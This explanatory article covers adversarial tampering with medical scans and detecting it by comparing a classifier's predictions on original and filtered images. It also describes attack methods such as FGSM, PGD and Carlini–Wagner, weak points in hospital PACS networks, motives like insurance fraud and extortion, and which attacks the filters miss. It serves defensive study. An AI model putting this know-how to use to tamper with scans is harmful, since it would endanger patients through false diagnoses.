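# Detecting adversarial tampering in medical images by comparing predictions on original and filtered inputs

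## How can a scan be altered so that diagnostic software misreads it?

Adversarial tampering with a medical image is a deliberate change to its pixels that makes diagnostic software misread it. The change can be too slight for a radiologist to notice. Researchers have used such changes to fool software that reads chest X-rays, retinal photographs, pictures of skin lesions and CT scans. One type of defence runs the software twice, first on the scan as received and then on a filtered copy. A filter here is any operation that produces a second version of the image, such as blurring or JPEG compression. If the two predictions differ too much, the system flags the scan. This check needs no untouched original for comparison, which makes it attractive to a hospital that cannot be sure what the scanner originally produced.

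### What the software computes

At the core of much diagnostic software sits an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each diagnosis on its list. These raw scores, called logits, have no fixed scale. Where the diagnoses exclude one another, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

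Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Suppose a model for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) gives a logit of 2.0 for "pneumothorax" and 0.5 for "no finding". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 82% and 18%. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 1.5.

But a patient can have several conditions at once, so many chest X-ray models treat each finding as a separate yes-or-no question. They apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit $z$. The resulting probabilities need not add up to 1, and a finding counts as present when its probability passes a cutoff such as 0.5.

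An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed so that a model gives a wrong output. It works because there are so many pixels. The output of a classifier that takes in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, depends on about 150,000 input values. Random noise raises the output at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker who can work out how each value affects the output can change all of them in the harmful direction, so the effects add up even if each change is tiny.

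Researchers usually put a ceiling on the nudges. This is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$:

$$\max_i \, |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the original and $x'_i$ its value after the attack. The budget is a fraction of the intensity range. In an image with 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, a budget of 2/255 lets each pixel become at most two levels lighter or darker. It places no limit on how many pixels may change, and usually nearly all of them do.

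Four attacks turn up again and again as standard tests. They differ in what they optimise:

- FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) increases the model's error on the correct diagnosis as much as it can in a single step.
- PGD (projected gradient descent) increases the same error over many small steps, always within the budget.
- DeepFool minimises the size of the change that carries the image into another class.
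- The Carlini–Wagner attack shrinks the lead of the correct class's logit over its nearest rival until the rival wins, by a chosen amount if the attacker wants a confident mistake.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute the perturbation directly, which is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack the attacker has no copy, and one option is to compute the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

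### Attacks on medical models

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried PGD on three classifiers they had trained themselves. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina (fundus images), pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The budget was 0.02, or about five grey levels out of 255 if intensities run from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly, with "clean" meaning untampered.

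| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The white-box attack succeeded on every image. The models' average confidence in their wrong predictions was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on clean images, so a hospital checking for low-confidence predictions would not have noticed the attack. For the black-box attack, the team trained a second network of the same design and used it to create the perturbations. These transferred to the original models almost perfectly for retinal images and less well for skin images. Finlayson and colleagues thought an attacker would often find a suitable substitute network, because most successful medical models at the time were built from the same few pretrained networks.

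In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) again used ResNet-50 on the same three tasks and varied the maximum change per pixel from 0.2/255 to 5/255, where 1/255 is one grey level. PGD and Carlini–Wagner reduced accuracy to below 1% with changes smaller than one grey level. FGSM was weaker, and at 1/255 the skin model still classified 30% of images correctly. Models that had to distinguish more diagnoses were mostly fooled by smaller changes. At 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16% for a two-class chest X-ray model and 3% for a four-class one, though the four-class model was also less accurate on clean images (84% against 94%).

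Ma and colleagues give a typical budget of more than 8/255 for natural images (photographs of everyday scenes), and they conclude that medical models are much easier to attack. The eightfold gap probably overstates the difference, because the natural-image figure comes from an earlier paper on targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong class. The attacks Ma and colleagues ran could produce any wrong class, which is much easier against a model with hundreds of classes.

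Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the vulnerability. The first is that medical scans can be full of biological texture, and in some of them the regions where a small change affects the output are unusually large. They call this only a partial answer, since natural images can have complicated textures too. They give more weight to the second reason, which is the model's excess capacity. ResNet-50 has far more capacity than a task like "pneumothorax or not" requires, and an oversized network on a simple task tends to develop a steep error surface, where a small change to the image sharply raises the error. They plotted this surface around individual images by shifting each one by up to 8/255 in two directions. The error rose steeply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the natural ones. This is better evidence than the borrowed figure because both kinds of image went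 through the same procedure. However, the plots still cover only single examples, and a more direct test would be to train smaller networks on the same scans and attack those.

Later papers have added other explanations for this fragility. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a May 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, collects several from the literature, including that medical images are highly standardised and that their foreground and background look alike. Papers also continue to report the fragility itself. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI under a perturbation budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. The fragility also extends beyond classifiers. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked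 two models that write whole reports on chest CT scans.

### Where in the hospital it could happen

In these experiments, the researchers had the image and the model on their own computers. An attacker in a hospital would have to gain access to the scan before it reached the diagnostic software.

The scanner builds the image and saves it as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. It sends the file over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), a central server that stores scans and delivers them to radiologists' workstations. A copy then goes from the PACS to the diagnostic software, which may run in the hospital or elsewhere. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, for example, hospitals send images from their local systems to a shared platform, which forwards each one to an AI product suited to the body part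 and type of scan. The product then returns its interpretation to the platform.

Someone with access could change the pixels at almost any of these points. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe an authorised test at a working hospital in which they covertly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network, then intercepted and altered its scans in transit. With a quick search, they also found 842 PACS servers, which archive scans, exposed to the internet. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite four surveys between 2015 and 2020 that each found hundreds, with numbers growing over time. A digital signature added at the scanner would expose any later change to the file, but not tampering before the image exists. Finlayson and colleagues describe such a case, in which an eye doctor fixes a specially computed patch to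 the camera lens.

The stage at which an attacker alters the image also limits how small the change can be. A perturbation of 0.3/255 disappears if any later step saves the image with 256 grey levels, because rounding restores the original values. Unless the file format stores finer gradations, an attacker who alters the image early in the chain would need a larger perturbation than one who alters it just before the software reads it.

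### Who might want to

Finlayson and colleagues discuss financial motives in the most detail. They imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only after software has confirmed the diagnosis from a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb pictures of borderline moles to get surgery approved, and a human reviewer would find it hard to object because even experts disagree on such cases. They mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. An insurer could also perturb mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery, and a drug company could perturb the scans that measure whether tumours shrank in its trial.

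Mirsky and colleagues add sabotage and extortion. A rival might spoil a competitor's research, or a political opponent might cause a candidate to be falsely diagnosed with cancer. An extortionist could alter a few scans in an archive and demand payment for revealing which ones. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described a similar possibility at a European radiology congress in 2026, in which attackers corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files instead of encrypting them all.

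These plots do not all require the same method. Mirsky and colleagues used an image-generating neural network, rather than invisible perturbations, to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Such forgeries can deceive radiologists as well as software. The political plot needs a forgery because doctors have to believe the tumour is real. A perturbation leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, so it is useful only where the software's output affects a decision without a person looking closely at the same image. Such situations were mostly hypothetical in 2018. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) suggests the threat may grow as hospitals integrate AI more closely with PACS, automated triage and cloud services.

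### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial perturbation against a hospital. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) that there had been no CT-GAN-style attack either. Figures on ordinary cyberattacks are scarce too. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically.

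The one claim to the contrary describes a believable scenario but not a documented case. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack, dated May 2026, on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the east of England. Someone supposedly altered 340 to 400 images over six weeks, by up to 4/255 per pixel, in the software that passes scans from the PACS to the AI tool. The report names no trust, vendor or author, and no other outlet seems to have carried the story. The account also seems inconsistent, because the perturbation was meant to produce confident negative readings, yet the vendor supposedly noticed it because too many scores fell in the middle of the range.

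The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no tampering has happened, because a hospital that never checks its images for tampering is unlikely to find any. But it does mean that every published detection result comes from images that researchers altered themselves.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test the check on a mix of tampered and clean images. Each image gets a disagreement score, which measures how far the prediction on the filtered copy is from the prediction on the original. The check flags images that score above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of tampered images flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged.

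Suppose four tampered images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and five clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.35, the check flags three of the four tampered images and one of the five clean ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

Both rates depend on the threshold, so papers often also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a tampered and a clean image, and the tampered one scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

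Researchers also use AUROC for diagnostic models, with diseased and healthy patients in place of tampered and clean images. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack lowered their retinal model's AUROC from 0.910 to 0.000, which means every diseased eye received a lower disease score than every healthy one.

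## Why would filtering an image expose tampering?

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for one particular set of pixel values. Blurring the image or rounding its intensities changes those values slightly, which can disrupt the perturbation while leaving a collapsed lung clearly visible. A diagnosis that changes sharply after such mild filtering therefore looks suspicious.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) built a detector on this idea in *Feature Squeezing*. They reasoned that images hold far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. A filter "squeezes" an image by turning many slightly different versions of it into the same one, which leaves attackers less detail to manipulate.

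### The check step by step

1. Run the model on the image as received, $x$, and record the probability of each class.
2. Apply each filter $T_k$ to $x$ and run the same model on each filtered copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original ones. This sum is called the L1 distance.
4. Keep the largest of these distances as the disagreement score.
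5. Flag the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

In symbols, with $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_k \sum_j \left| p_j(x) - p_j(T_k(x)) \right|$$

The difference between the two predictions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when the model assigns all probability to one class before filtering and to another class afterwards.

For example, a model might give probabilities for "pneumothorax" and "no finding". An attacker has altered a scan to hide a pneumothorax, and the model's output is (0.03, 0.97). Filtering the scan changes the output to (0.88, 0.12), so the score is |0.03 − 0.88| + |0.97 − 0.12| = 1.70. Filtering a clean scan of another patient changes the output from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.92, 0.08), a score of 0.06. Any threshold between the two scores separates these scans.

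Xu and colleagues keep the largest distance because different filters work against different attacks, and a hospital would not know which attack to expect. But on a clean image, the largest distance comes from the filter that does the most damage, so adding filters can add false alarms.

The check doesn't change the diagnostic model and requires one extra prediction per filter. It can be set up using only clean images, because the threshold is based on how much filtering changes the model's predictions on them. Detectors trained on examples of attacks need many examples and may miss new kinds of attack.

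### Flips and other scores

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, used a simpler rule. They flagged an image whenever the filtered copy got a different class from the original (a flip). The rule detected 95% of 21,673 attacked images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Of the images it flagged, 97.8% were attacks, though this figure depends on the proportion of attacked images in the test set.

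The two rules can give different results. If the probability of pneumothorax drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the class flips but the L1 score is only 0.04. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the class stays the same but the score is 0.88. The flip rule therefore flags trivial changes in borderline cases and misses large drops in confidence that don't change the class. It has no threshold, so changing the filter is the only way to adjust its sensitivity.

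Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder as the filter, meaning a neural network trained to reproduce its input. They compared the two predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j + q_j}{2}$$

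Here $p$ and $q$ are the predictions before and after filtering, and the result lies between 0 and 1. The tampered scan above scores 0.63 and the clean one 0.003. Unlike the L1 distance, this score gives extra weight to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. A rise from 1% to 4% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 53%.

When a model is nearly certain, however, its probabilities can barely change even if its logits change a lot. If filtering cuts a two-class model's logit margin from 12 to 8, the probability of the predicted class stays above 99.9% and the L1 score is below 0.001. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) avoids this problem by using the logits directly. Its method adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much each rival class's logit gains, on average, on that of the predicted class. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse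 than others, so the method compares each gain with what is usual for that pair on clean images. The direction of the change is also informative, because noise tends to move an attacked image's logits back towards the true class but moves a clean image's logits in no particular direction. The paper reports detecting 99% of PGD attacks on two sets of everyday photographs, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

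### Models that report many findings

The L1 score above assumes that the diagnoses are mutually exclusive, so it needs adapting for chest X-ray models that score each finding separately. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes an open-source library of such models, including classifiers with 18 outputs.

Summing the differences across all 18 outputs can hide an attack. Suppose filtering a clean scan shifts each output by 0.05, for a total of 0.90. On a tampered scan, filtering raises the pneumothorax output from 0.05 to 0.95 and changes no others, so the total is also 0.90. The largest change in any single output distinguishes the two scans, since it is 0.05 for the clean scan and 0.90 for the tampered one.

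Using the largest change across all findings as the score gives each finding a chance to cause a false alarm. If each of 18 findings independently exceeded the threshold in 1% of clean scans, about 17% of clean scans would be flagged. Real findings often change together, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold would still have to be higher than for a single finding. Models with one output avoid this problem. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses the change in a single sigmoid output as the score.

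A flip needs a new definition too, because a model that predicts many findings has no single predicted class. The obvious choice is to count a flip when any finding crosses its cutoff. Cutoffs differ between findings. The *TorchXRayVision* models set each one at the raw value with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, then rescale the output so that the cutoff becomes 0.5.

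The stretching also affects the disagreement score. With a raw cutoff of 0.1, a shift from 0.05 to 0.15 becomes a shift from 0.25 to 0.53, which is nearly three times as large. The best cutoff also varies between datasets, according to *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), so the same change after filtering could count as a flip in one hospital and not in another.

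Little research exists to guide these choices. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) concludes that chest X-ray models with several findings are harder both to attack and to defend. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that researchers had rarely tried to evaluate the robustness of deep diagnostic models.

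### The two conditions

Whichever score it uses, the check depends on two conditions, which Xu and colleagues state. Filtering must undo the effect of the perturbation on a tampered image, and it must leave the prediction for a clean image roughly unchanged. The check misses an attack if the first condition fails and raises a false alarm if the second fails.

The first condition is plausible because the attacker has fitted the perturbation to one specific image. Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to the details of that image, so even random noise partly cancels their effect. The filter only has to move the prediction away from the one the attacker wanted, even if it doesn't restore the correct diagnosis.

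The second condition depends on classifiers tolerating ordinary distortion fairly well. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a network recognises a zebra photograph with 99.97% confidence, and still recognises it with high confidence after they turn it grey, resize it, compress it or blur it. Meng and Chen offer a geometric explanation. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and a perturbation usually moves an image out of that part. An autoencoder trained on clean images moves it back, but hardly moves an image that was already there.

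A stronger filter removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. One filter that Xu and colleagues tried raised accuracy on attacked photographs from 2% to 77% but lowered it on clean ones from 95% to 89%. The check can tolerate some of this damage because the hospital still uses the diagnosis from the original image and uses the filtered copy only for comparison.

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of two or three filters on three standard sets of non-medical images, using 100 attacked images for each type of attack. The attackers had full access to the model but did not know about the check. The detection rate in the table covers only attacks that changed the prediction.

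| Images | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.003 | 98% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 (very small colour photographs) | 1.14 | 85% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet (ordinary photographs) | 1.21 | 86% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The paper's summary gives detection rates of 98% for MNIST and 85% for the other two, with false alarms around 5%. That false alarm rate is a little low for ImageNet. The team chose each threshold so that at most 5% of one half of the clean images exceeded it, but 8.3% of the other half of the ImageNet images did.

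The thresholds show that the second condition holds better for some kinds of images than others. Filtering hardly affects predictions on clean digits, so a score of 0.003 is already unusual. It changes predictions on some clean photographs so much that the threshold has to be above 1. In a two-class model, a threshold that high would make the L1 rule flag fewer images than the flip rule. If the predicted class stays the same, each class's probability can change by at most 0.5, for a score of 1, so the L1 rule would flag only the larger flips.

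The average detection rates also hide big differences between attacks. The check caught at least 91% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks on photographs, but only 21% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. For BIM, an iterative version of FGSM that closely resembles PGD, it caught 55% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than these filters can undo. Carlini–Wagner variants accounted for six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on ImageNet, which raised the averages. A test made up mostly of FGSM and PGD, which are common in medical studies, could give a much lower detection rate.

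The detection rates also depend on how many false alarms are acceptable. To compare their method with MagNet, Xu and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 threshold until only 1.3% of clean images exceeded it. Their detection rate dropped to 62%, compared with 50% for MagNet. On handwritten digits, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, MagNet's detection rate was 96% and theirs was 79%.

### How far the logits must move

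Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derived an exact limit on when a filter can flip a prediction. The limit involves the logit margin on the original image, $\gamma$, and the logit change, $\Delta$, which lists each class's logit after filtering minus its logit before. The length of $\Delta$, written $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

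Suppose the model predicts class $a$ on the original image and filtering flips the prediction to class $b$.

1. On the original image, $a$ led $b$ by at least $\gamma$.
2. On the filtered copy, $b$ has caught up with $a$ or overtaken it.
3. So $b$ must have gained at least $\gamma$ on $a$, which means that $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \ge \gamma$.
4. For any two numbers, $(\Delta_b - \Delta_a)^2 \le 2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2)$, because the right side minus the left side is $(\Delta_a + \Delta_b)^2$, which cannot be negative.
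5. The squares of $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are part of the sum in $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, so together they cannot exceed it.

Taking square roots gives the condition for a flip:

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

In a two-class model, a margin of 4 between the logits means a probability of 98%. A logit change of length 2 can close a gap of at most 2.83, so it cannot flip the class. A change of length 3 can close a gap of up to 4.24, so it may flip the class, depending on its direction. If the leading logit falls by 2.12 and the other rises by 2.12, the class flips. If both rise by 2.12, the change has the same length but the margin stays at 4. For a single finding with its own sigmoid output and a cutoff of 0.5, the prediction can flip only if the logit moves at least as far as its distance from zero.

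The inequality holds for any classifier and any filter, but it has little practical use on its own, because measuring the logit change requires running the model on the filtered copy. Kalita and Singh avoid this by using a calibration set. For each calibration image, they multiply the largest logit change caused by the filters by √2, then find a value that, say, 95% of the results stay below. A new image whose margin exceeds this value is treated as safe from flips without being filtered. The chance that an image passes this test and still flips is at most 5%, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration images. The guarantee held in all 84 runs that tested it, but only 23% of images had a large enough margin to pass.

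### What disagreement adds to confidence

In the inequality, whether filtering flips a prediction depends on the image's margin and the logit change. The margin is already known from the original prediction, so filtering is worthwhile only if the logit change adds information beyond the margin.

Kalita and Singh first compared predictions on original and filtered versions of clean images, to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They used six mild filters: a 2° rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Three of their four datasets contained everyday photographs. The fourth, OCTMNIST, contained cross-sectional scans of the retina, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The models ranged from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. Some were trained from scratch, and others reused a network pretrained on photographs.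 Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations in total, with three random seeds for each setup.

Each image received a consistency score with two equally weighted parts. The first was the share of filters that left the predicted class unchanged, and the second was higher when filtering changed the model's confidence less. The baseline for comparison was the model's confidence on the original image, which is the probability it assigned to the predicted class.

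On average, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions better than consistency did in every family of models. For the pretrained convolutional networks, the AUROC was 0.876 with confidence and 0.819 with consistency. On the retinal scans, the figures were 0.778 and 0.693. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

To find out why, Kalita and Singh compared correctly and incorrectly classified images with similar margins. The filters moved the logits of both groups almost equally, so the size of the logit change distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. Adding the logit change and the share of unchanged predictions to a model that already used the margin improved the AUROC by 0.003.

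An earlier paper, *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019), observed that wrong predictions are less stable under image transformations and proposed using this to detect errors. The two findings are compatible. Wrong predictions do flip more often, but mostly because their margins are small, and the margin can be measured without filtering. In a hospital, a flip on a clean scan will therefore usually mean only that the case is borderline.

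The argument fails when something has corrupted the model's confidence. In the worked example, the model was 97% sure of its diagnosis on the tampered scan and 95% sure on the clean one, so confidence alone would rank the tampered scan as safer. Filtering distinguishes the two scans because it moves the gap between the two logits by about 5.5 on the tampered scan and by 0.5 on the clean one.

Kalita and Singh predicted this exception before testing it with PGD on CIFAR-10 photographs. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. Flagging high-confidence images instead would give an AUROC of 0.63 here and more at larger budgets, but it would be a poor defence against DeepFool, which stops as soon as the class changes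 and often leaves the model with low confidence.

Random noise can inflate confidence in a similar way. On noisy but unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs, the change in prediction after blurring identified the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. This change is useful for catching misdiagnoses, but a tamper detector that flags a noisy, untampered image has raised a false alarm.

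## Which filters are used, and what does each one remove?

Some attacks alter nearly every pixel slightly, while others alter a few pixels drastically, and a filter that removes one kind of change may barely affect the other. When Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs, BIM changed 98% of the pixels by about one grey level at most. One version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 0.3% of them, but by up to 90% of the intensity range.

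### Rounding intensities

Rounding leaves an image with fewer grey levels. If a pixel's value $x$ runs from 0 to 1, rounding it to $i$ bits gives

$$Q_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left(x\,(2^i - 1)\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

Reducing an image to 4 bits leaves 16 grey levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel at 100 rounds to 102, and still does if an attacker shifts it to 98. A pixel at 110 also rounds to 102, but if an attacker shifts it to 112, it rounds to 119. So rounding erases most small changes and magnifies the rest. If the image uses all grey levels about equally, a shift of two levels moves about 2 in 17 pixels past a rounding point, and each of those changes by 17 levels, so the average change is still about two levels.

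This may explain why rounding worked unevenly on photographs. When Xu and colleagues rounded ImageNet images to 4 bits, they restored the correct class for more than 80% of images under one type of Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 5% under FGSM and 4% under BIM. Carlini–Wagner makes the smallest changes it can, so a little disruption often undoes them. FGSM and BIM push almost every pixel in the harmful direction, and enough of that change seems to remain after rounding to keep the prediction wrong.

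Rounding works best when most pixels are far from a cutoff. The pixels in images of handwritten digits are nearly all black or white, so rounding to 1 bit is enough. A pixel below 0.2 stays below the 0.5 cutoff after a change of 0.3, so it still rounds to 0. On digits, 1-bit rounding undid every attack by another Carlini–Wagner variant and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. It cannot restore a pixel that an attacker has turned from black to white.

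In a scan, rounding can merge two tissues whose brightness differs by less than one step. Training the diagnostic model on rounded images too can limit the damage, but this requires a new model. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes such a method for COVID-19 models, which kept accuracy high under six attacks.

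### Smoothing with neighbouring pixels

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Suppose eight pixels in a 3×3 window have the values 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103, and an attacker has set the ninth to 255. The median is 101, so the altered value disappears, whereas averaging the window would give 118. A 3×3 median can discard up to four such outliers, so median filters work well against attacks that change few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter restored at least 85% of the images under few-pixel Carlini–Wagner attacks, while 4-bit rounding restored at most 10%. However, a median filter also removes genuine bright specks one pixel wide.

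Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma$. If a striped pattern repeats $f$ times per pixel, the blur leaves this fraction of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ = 1 pixel preserves about 11% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 3 pixels and 82% for stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. It therefore removes most of a perturbation that varies quickly from pixel to pixel but little of a broad, smooth one. It also weakens equally fine real texture and edges by the same amount.

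For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them. Random noise differs from patch to patch and tends to cancel, while an edge that all the patches share stays sharp. The filter works less well on images with little repetition, and Xu and colleagues did not use it on handwritten digits because similar patches were hard to find. It can also blur a faint structure into the surrounding tissue if patches of the two look alike.

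The table gives their results for each filter on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks. For non-local means, they searched an 11×11-pixel area for 3×3 patches, with a strength setting of 4. They set the detection thresholds by the same 5% rule as in their tests of combined filters.

| Filter | Attacked images classified correctly | Clean images classified correctly | Detection rate of this filter alone |
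|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 69.7% | – |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 30.6% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.1% | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| Median, 2×2 | 68.1% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| Median, 3×3 | 67.2% | 62.1% | 74.9% |
| Non-local means | 57.1% | 65.4% | 74.7% |

The 2×2 median filter restored the most images and detected the most attacks. The larger window was better against BIM, restoring 41% of images instead of 28%, but it reduced clean accuracy more and did slightly worse overall.

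The check still works if filtering damages clean images slightly, but too much damage lowers the detection rate. With rounding alone, the rate rose from 61% at 5 bits to 75% at 3 bits, then fell to 29% at 2 bits and 8% at 1 bit. The harshest settings changed the predictions on clean photographs so much that the threshold had to be set just below 2, the highest possible score.

### JPEG compression

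JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. This step, the discrete cosine transform, loses almost nothing. The loss comes from quantisation, which replaces the strength $C$ of each pattern with the nearest multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat{C} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(C/q)$$

JPEG usually rounds the strength of fine patterns in larger steps. With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 7 rounds to 0 and disappears, while one of strength 33 becomes 40. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger. JPEG therefore removes faint, fine detail, including much of a typical perturbation, and at low quality it leaves visible block edges. It removes much less from a scan that was already JPEG-compressed at similar settings.

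Early evidence for JPEG compression as a filter was weak. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255. The compression was severe and the perturbation large, and the experiment did not measure how compression affected clean images.

### Matching the strength to the image

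No single filter strength suits every image. Liang and colleagues found that fooling a model with a simple handwritten digit took a perturbation at least 50 times as large as fooling it with a colour photograph, so a filter strong enough to remove the digit's perturbation would ruin the photograph.

In their experiments with FGSM, two levels were too few for photographs and six were too many for digits. When they rounded every image to two levels, they detected 94% of attacks on digits and 94% of attacks on photographs, but only 58% of the photographs they flagged were attacks, compared with 99% of the digits. With six levels, 91% of the flagged photographs were attacks, though the detection rate for photographs fell to 85%. They detected only 7% of attacks on digits at this setting because the perturbation of 0.2 was wider than one of the six intervals, so rounding moved the altered pixels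 to a new level instead of restoring the old one.

Liang and colleagues therefore set the strength by the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its grey levels are:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$. An image of a single grey has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, they average the entropies of the three colour channels. The rule is:

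- Below 4, round to two levels.
- From 4 to 5, round to four levels.
- Above 5, round to six levels and then smooth, averaging each pixel with its nearest neighbours along its row and column.

In the last case, the filter keeps either the rounded or the smoothed value of each pixel, whichever is closer to the original. This prevents excessive blurring.

The rule adapts to the image but not to the attack. On photographs, the detection rate fell from 90% to 79% when the FGSM budget rose from 1/255 to 2/255. Entropy can also be misleading for scans because it does not depend on where the grey levels lie. If 70% of a scan is black background and the rest uses the other levels evenly, its entropy is about 3.3, and the rule would reduce the anatomy to black and white. A hospital would have to measure entropy only inside the body or find new cutoffs.

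### Scans with more than 256 grey levels

These filter settings come from images with 256 grey levels. A CT scan usually has 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, and some scans are stored in 16-bit files. CT values are in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Before a scan reaches the model, software often applies a window, which stretches a chosen range of values over the full brightness scale and turns values outside that range black or white. The software then shrinks the image to the model's input size.

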